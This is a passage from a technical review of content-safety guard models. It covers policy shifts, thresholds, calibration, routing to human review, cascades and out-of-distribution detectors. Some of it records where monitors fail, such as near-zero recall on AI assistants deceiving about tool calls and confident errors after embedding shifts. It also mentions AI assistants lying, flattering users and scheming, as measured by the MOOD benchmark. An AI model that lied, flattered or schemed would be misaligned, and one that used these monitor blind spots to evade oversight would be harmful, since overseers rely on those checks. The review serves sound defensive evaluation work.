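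Without the privacy items, the larger guard's accuracy falls 6 points between the splits (from 85.6% to 79.5%) instead of 16. It has learned to follow many new rules that move a familiar boundary, but not one that reverses the usual logic. Its high Shift PSS doesn't reflect this failure because privacy is one of three categories with a single held-out policy. The rule never changes within those categories, so they should supply no pairs for the score.

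### What the matched pairs contributed

PolicyShiftGuard's training has two stages. In the first, the guard learns from images with complete policies, whose order and labels vary. The second stage uses the 1,908 pairs of blocking and allowing policies, and adds a penalty for each pair to the usual one for wrong answers:

penalty = max(0, m − [s(block | strict policy) − s(block | permissive policy)])

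Here s is the guard's score for blocking the image and m is the required margin. If m is 1 and the guard scores the image 2.0 under the strict policy and 1.6 under the other, the penalty is 0.6. The penalty falls to zero only when the strict policy's score is at least 1 higher. A guard that reacts to the image alone gives the same score under both policies, so its penalty is always m.

For the 7-billion-parameter guard, the second stage raised Shift F1 from 57.9 to 67.0 and Shift PSS from 57.5 to 70.4, but lowered Adaptive PSS from 83.1 to 73.8. Training on the same pairs without the penalty gave an average F1 of 59.2, lower than the 72.9 from skipping the second stage. The pairs helped on held-out policies only when the training objective compared the two answers directly.

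The smaller guard gained almost nothing on held-out policies. Its Shift F1 rose from 46.4 to 47.8, and its PSS fell from 52.2 to 50.5. The comparison covers only one pair of model sizes, but it suggests that 3 billion parameters may be too few for this method to teach a model to follow rules in general, at least for images.

The larger version also did well on SafeEditBench, a benchmark that another team introduced in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. The benchmark applies five policies to edited images. The larger version scored 61.7, compared with 48.7 for its base model and 49.4 for the best guard from the benchmark's developers.

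Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, show that changes in the rules are harder in one direction than the other. SingGuard is a family of guards with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters for text and images. Its developers edited or added rules so that some content changed label and some did not, then tested 500 examples of each kind. These are the accuracies of a general model and of SingGuard with written reasoning, apparently the 8-billion-parameter version:

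| Effect of the rule change | Qwen3-VL-8B, % | SingGuard, % |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content stays unsafe | 52.4 | 75.8 |
| Safe content stays safe | 94.4 | 91.6 |
| Unsafe content becomes safe | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Safe content becomes unsafe | 38.0 | 57.0 |

SingGuard was much better at enforcing the current rules, but no better at allowing newly permitted content. It still missed 43% of the content that a new rule prohibited. An operator who adds a restriction should therefore test it on examples that the old policy allowed.

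### A larger model that reasons over the policy

OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters. The model reads a written policy and a text, reasons step by step, and then labels the text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports its multi-policy accuracy. The model gets several policies at once in this test, and an item counts as correct only if the verdict is right under every policy.

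| Model | Multi-policy accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (base model) | 32.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b (base model) | 32.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2 |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2 |

These numbers look low partly because the scoring is strict. If a model was right 90% of the time on each of eight policies and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right only 43% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies each item had, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

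Guard training raised scores by 11.5 and 13.8 points over the base models, whereas several of the guards that Liu and colleagues tested did worse than their base models on a new policy. But the test is internal, and OpenAI doesn't show that the test policies were absent from training, so the gain may come partly from familiarity with OpenAI's rules. Size mattered much less than guard training, since the model with six times as many parameters scored only 2.7 points higher.

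On Shieldstral's 52-category test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 94.1%, 2.8 points above Shieldstral. The gpt-oss model had a fuller policy for each category and used its highest reasoning setting, so neither size nor reasoning alone explains the lead. Written reasoning didn't help PolicyShiftGuard. After the first training stage, the 7-billion-parameter version had a Shift F1 of 49.7 with reasoning and 57.9 without it, on the same images and labels.

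OpenAI warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for complex risks. The ToxicChat results fit this advice. The 20-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 79.9 with a short policy written for the test, while the 0.8-billion-parameter HaloGuard, whose developers used ToxicChat's training half, scored 83.5. That advantage depends on having labelled examples, which an operator with a newly written rule usually lacks. OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard can take too much time and computing power to check all the content on a platform.

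## Thresholds, confidence and passing uncertain cases on

Most guards give each text a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. On new data, a guard may no longer score harmful texts above benign ones, or it may still rank them well but need a different threshold. An operator with some labelled examples can correct the threshold in minutes, but a guard that ranks texts poorly usually needs more training.

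These invented scores, for four benign and four harmful items in each set, show the difference:

| Data | Benign scores | Harmful scores | AUROC | Harmful caught at 0.5 | Benign flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 1.00 | 4 | 0 |
| New set A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.60 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| New set B | 0.10, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 | 0.15, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.56 | 1 | 0 |

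With a threshold of 0.5, the guard has an F1 of 0.40 on both new sets. On set A, lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four harmful items without a false alarm. On set B, catching all four requires a threshold of 0.15, which also flags three of the four benign items. AUROC differs between the two sets because it measures how well the guard ranks harmful items above benign ones, regardless of the threshold.

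Most of the experiments so far, including the comparisons of guards with their base models, report only an F1 score at one fixed threshold. That score can't show whether a guard did badly because of its threshold or for another reason. One exception is the test of Qwen3Guard-8B on regulatory violations, where changing the threshold was enough to raise F1 sharply, so the failure was largely due to the threshold.

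### Measuring the two failures separately

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, measured both failures in one experiment. They tested probes, which are simple linear classifiers applied to a model's internal state, rather than guard models. They trained probes at four layers of each of two vision-language models, with 2.2 and 8 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks of photographs and requests, VSCBench and MSSBench. They trained each probe on one benchmark, set its threshold to flag 5% of that benchmark's benign items, and then applied it to the other. This gave 16 combinations of model, layer and training benchmark.

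When probes were moved from MSSBench to VSCBench, they flagged 55.0–79.5% of the benign items instead of 5%. Resetting the thresholds on VSCBench's benign items brought the rate to 4.2–5.1% in all 16 combinations. This was guaranteed, because the same items were used to set and test the thresholds.

The new thresholds didn't help the probes find harm. Average recall was only 6.4–14.4%, and choosing the best threshold using the test labels raised it to just 6.9–14.8%. AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.67, so the probes were poor at ranking harmful items above benign ones. Probes transferred in the other direction, from VSCBench to MSSBench, flagged 1.7–13.6% of benign items before any adjustment. An operator who checked only the false-positive rate might have thought some of them were working.

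Probes trained on the target benchmark had a recall of 34.4–88.9%, but this range appears to come from tests in which the same photograph could be in both the training and test data. On unseen photographs, recall was 29.9–41.3% and AUROC was 0.88–0.90. The loss from moving a probe to another benchmark is smaller when compared with these results, though still large.

Text classifiers seem to keep more of their ability to rank harmful inputs above harmless ones on new data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, leaving out one dataset at a time and testing on it. Probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama had an AUROC of 0.996 on test items from familiar datasets and 0.912 on items from the omitted ones.

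But 0.912 mixes the two failures, because Fomin pooled the scores from all the omitted datasets before calculating it. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely harmful or entirely benign, so many of the comparisons are between items from different datasets, scored by different versions of the probe. If one version gives higher scores to everything, the pooled AUROC falls, even though a separate threshold for each dataset could correct the problem.

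### Guards and general models on the same items

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compares four guards with six general models on the same items. The benchmark, released in September 2026, takes about 200 items from each of seven existing test sets: BeaverTails, XSTest, Ethics, WildGuard, Aegis, ToxiGen and ToxiChat (Reddit dialogues, not the chatbot prompts in ToxicChat). About half of the items from each set are harmful. The guards have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so none is small. Hu left Ethics out of the guard comparison because content guards aren't meant to judge whether everyday actions are immoral.

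The last two columns apply Hu's cost formula to 1,000 items of which 5% are harmful:

cost = 1,000 × [(1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate]

Here π is the share of harmful items and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm.

| Moderator | Benign flagged, % | Harmful missed, % | Cost if λ = 1 | Cost if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 4.8 | 34.5 | 63 | 218 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 13.1 | 10.9 | 130 | 179 |
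| ShieldGemma, 9B | 3.8 | 50.2 | 61 | 287 |
| Aegis, 7B | 18.7 | 16.7 | 186 | 261 |
| General models, average | 32.9 | 18.2 | 322 | 404 |
| Passing everything | 0 | 100 | 50 | 500 |

All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the average general model. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, including most of those from BeaverTails, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Its threshold may also be too high for this data, since it flagged under 4% of benign items. Hu doesn't report AUROC, so the effects of the policy and the threshold are hard to separate.

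The best guard depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss counts ten times as much, WildGuard has the lowest weighted error. If the two count equally, ShieldGemma has the lowest weighted error of the guards, but using no guard at all would produce even less.

On average, the general models flagged 33% of the benign items in the six test sets, but the average falls to about 23% without Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged about 82%. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 11%, fewer than WildGuard or Aegis, but missed half of the harmful items. The format of the question also affects the results. The models answered (A) to flag an item and (B) to pass it, and swapping the letters cut Llama-3.1-8B's false alarms on XSTest from 97% to 33%.

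The WildGuard and Aegis models trained on data that overlap with the test sets of the same names. Hu reported those results separately from the others. This made little difference to calibration, but the table's averages for false alarms and misses appear to include the overlapping results. Hu also separated only the results with documented, direct overlap. WildGuard's training data include some of the older public data behind Aegis, for example, so the other results don't all come from sources new to the models.

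### Calibration and temperature scaling

A guard is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts N verdicts into M groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

The sum runs over the M groups, and n_m is the number of verdicts in group m. Suppose a guard gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 68 (85%) right. It gives another 20 with 60% confidence and gets 12 (60%) right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08, or 8 points.

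In Safety-Flag, ECE was 7.6 points for Aegis, 9.2 for WildGuard, 15.5 for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8 for ShieldGemma, compared with an average of 20.5 for the general models. Llama-3.1-8B distorts this average as well. The other five average about 17, so ShieldGemma was no better calibrated than they were on average. Without the overlapping results, the guards averaged 13 points.

A well-calibrated model can still be a poor moderator. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five general models that Hu ranked, but missed 54% of the harmful items across all seven test sets.

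*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger variation between test sets. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0 points on the OpenAI moderation set and 68.1 on harmful requests from HarmBench, which means it missed most of those requests with high confidence. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 4.4 points on SimpleSafetyTests to 33.8 on the OpenAI set. Its ECE was 19.7 on its own test prompts, so poor calibration isn't limited to unfamiliar data.

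Temperature scaling is the standard correction for overconfidence. For a two-way verdict, the guard's probability that a text is unsafe comes from a raw score z, which is positive if the guard favours "unsafe" and negative if it favours "safe". Temperature scaling divides every z by the same number T:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

With z = 3, the probability is 0.95 when T is 1 and 0.73 when T is 3. Dividing by a positive number never changes the sign of z, so a text with a probability above 0.5 stays above 0.5. It also never changes the order of the scores. The verdicts, recall, false-positive rate and AUROC therefore all stay the same. (This assumes a threshold of 0.5. If the operator flags texts only above 0.9, the example would go from flagged to passed unless the operator converted the threshold too.)

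Temperature scaling therefore fixes neither of the two failures in the invented example. Hu fitted a temperature to each general model, and the values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so all the models had been overconfident. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 36.8 points to 11.8, but the model still flagged just as many benign items.

Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half. Both halves contain items from the same seven test sets, so the experiment doesn't show whether a temperature fitted on familiar data would still work on data from a new source.

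Liu, Huang and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which uses an input with no content to estimate a guard's bias towards one answer and then corrects for it. This correction can change verdicts because it moves the boundary between "safe" and "unsafe". Contextual calibration needs no labelled data and worked well for prompts, but temperature scaling worked better for responses.

### Sending uncertain cases to reviewers

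An operator can also try to send a person the items the guard is most likely to get wrong. In Hu's abstention test, the general models classified the half of the items on which they were most confident, and the other half went to review. The error rate on the automated half was lower for every model, but by varying amounts.

| Model | Errors per 1,000 items, all automated | Errors left after review of the least confident 500 |
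|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 136 | 22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 173 | 42 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 322 | 124 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 464 | 166 |

These counts are calculated from Hu's error rates, on the assumption that the reviewers are always right. Choosing the 500 items at random would remove half of OLMo-2-7B's errors, leaving 161. Choosing them by confidence left 124, so confidence helped only a little.

Reviewing more items finds fewer errors per item. For Gemma-2-9B, the 200 least confident items contain about 72 errors and the next 300 contain about 59. An operator with a million messages a day couldn't review half of them, and reviewing even 20% would mean 200,000 decisions a day.

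Hu doesn't report the guards' error rates when some items are sent for review, but does report AURC, the error rate averaged over every possible share of automated items. Lower scores are better. WildGuard scored 0.069 and ShieldGemma 0.174, compared with 0.140 for the average general model. ShieldGemma's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which of its verdicts need checking.

A separate model can estimate whether a verdict is right. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) trained one on signals such as the moderation model's token probabilities, and it gave a better trade-off between accuracy and review cost than existing confidence measures. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests the idea for security guardrails on 13 datasets that were absent from training. The estimates were good at ranking correct verdicts above incorrect ones, but even the best had an expected calibration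 error (the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy) of 20.6 percentage points. This is a reason, on unfamiliar data, to review a fixed share of cases, starting with the least certain, rather than every case below a set confidence such as 90%.

### Passing cases to a larger guard

In a cascade, a small guard checks everything and passes its uncertain cases to a larger one. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, paired their 147-million-parameter guard with the 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard and tested the pair on PolyGuard, the 17-language benchmark on which HaloGuard raised false alarms in Hindi and Thai. (GLiNER Guard is a different model from the one by Zaratiana and colleagues, although both teams use the name GLiGuard.) The small guard was trained on WildGuard's English data and a Russian translation of them, so PolyGuard is new to it mainly in the other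 languages.

| Set-up | Prompts passed on, % | F1 on prompts | Responses passed on, % | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small guard alone | 0 | 66.2 | 0 | 49.1 |
| Passing on verdicts below 95% confidence | 43 | 77.4 | 35 | 65.0 |
| Passing on verdicts below 99% confidence | 62 | 81.1 | 58 | 70.2 |
| Large guard alone | 100 | 85.8 | 100 | 79.2 |

Most of the large gain comes from using the better guard more often. Sending a random 43% of the prompts to it would give an F1 of roughly 75, so choosing them by confidence added only 2 or 3 points. On responses, choosing by confidence added about 5 points at the lower cut-off.

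The cascade also saves little time. For single requests on an A100 graphics processor, the small guard took 0.020 seconds and the large one 0.051. With 43% of prompts passed on, the average is about 0.042 seconds. With 62% passed on, it is about 0.052, so running the large guard on everything would be about as fast and give a higher F1. The cascade would save more time under heavy traffic if the small guard gains more than the large one from processing requests in batches, but Minko and colleagues don't report the large guard's speed in that setting.

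Even with the cut-off at 99%, the cascade scored 9 points below the large guard on responses. The small guard evidently made mistakes with more than 99% confidence, so the cascade did not pass those cases to the large guard. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) describes the reliability of this kind of routing on shifted data as largely unexplored.

Zhang and colleagues tested cascades on unseen photographs. Each cascade paired a probe with a slower safety check by the vision-language model itself. When the slower check had to confirm everything the probe flagged, false positives fell to about 1% or less, but on the 2.2-billion-parameter model, recall also fell, from 34.9% to 4.2% on VSCBench and from 40.3% to 16.9% on MSSBench. When the slower check instead reviewed everything the probe had passed as safe, it ran on more than 90% of the traffic, and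 the cascade still did worse than the better of the two monitors alone.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A guard's confidence may have little to do with whether it has seen similar text before. A separate detector can estimate directly how unfamiliar a text is. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, using a benchmark called MOOD. MOOD covers misbehaviour by AI assistants, such as lying about a failed tool call or flattering the user, rather than content moderation in the usual sense.

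The researchers trained their own guards on a deliberately narrow dataset, so that they could be sure which failures were new. They then added one or both of two detectors:

- Perplexity measures how surprising a conversation is to a language model trained on safe conversations.
- Mahalanobis distance measures how far the guard's internal state is from the states that safe training conversations produce, allowing for how much those states normally vary.

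The combined score is the guard's score plus λ times the detector's score. The researchers chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, and set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe ones. These are the results for a 9-billion-parameter guard:

| Monitor | Recall on familiar failures, % | Average recall on seven new kinds of failure, % | Harmless Swahili flagged, % |
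|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 90.8 | 38.8 | 0.0 |
| With perplexity | 91.1 | 43.1 | 10.9 |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 91.3 | 44.8 | 98.4 |
| With both | 91.1 | 45.7 | 97.8 |

Adding both detectors raised recall from 46.3% to 70.0% on jailbreaks and from 37.1% to 51.4% on scheming. It hardly helped with insecure code or deception about tools, where recall stayed below 3%. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard with the best detectors matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter guard without them.

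The gain in recall came with more false alarms, shown in the last column. The Mahalanobis detector flagged almost all of the Swahili conversations, which are translations of harmless ones from the familiar test data. Perplexity alone gave more than half of the gain with far fewer false alarms.

After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data, its false-positive rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, still well above the 1% target, and its average recall stayed at 44.8%. They conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms. That is fair for a language the developers know about, but a real product receives many kinds of unusual harmless text, and somebody has to notice and label each kind. Swahili is the only kind in the benchmark, so the total amount of work is unknown.

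### When the errors are confident

Review and cascades both depend on the guard being less confident when it is wrong. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which the guard is no less confident when it is wrong. They studied classifiers that read embeddings from a separate language model, as Singapore's LionGuard 2 does. If the developer updates that model, the same text may produce a different embedding, and the classifier then receives inputs unlike its training data.

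The researchers trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on embeddings of online comments, half of them toxic, and then altered the embeddings to imitate an update. AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence, so an operator who sent every verdict below 80% to review would have caught only 28% of them. No other threshold would have helped, because the scores no longer separated toxic comments from non-toxic ones.

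Sahoo and colleagues describe the disturbance as a turn of about 1 degree, but it was probably larger. Their formula for the main version adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers. The total noise is about 0.6 times the length of the embedding, which turns it by about 31 degrees. They also report a collapse when they shifted every embedding in one fixed direction, by at most about 9 degrees. All of these shifts are simulated, and Sahoo and colleagues warn in the appendix that real updates may behave differently. The experiment shows that confident failure is possible, but it does not measure how often updates cause it.

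The drop in average confidence might also be easier to notice than the researchers imply. A fall from 0.85 to 0.73 should be clear over a few hundred items if the operator has a record of normal traffic. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a similar monitor that compares a guard's last 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference set. It detected 86.8% of the shifts, after about 40 items on average with the 100-score window.

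Most of the shifted data in that test were harmful prompts, while the reference data were benign, so the monitor may have detected a rise in the share of harmful prompts. That rise would change the scores even if the guard were working perfectly. On more varied traffic, like that of a real product, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong reset the monitor on representative data. An alarm also doesn't show whether the guard no longer scores harmful items above benign ones or only needs a new threshold. To find out, the operator still has to label a sample of the new traffic, with enough harmful and benign items to compare their scores.
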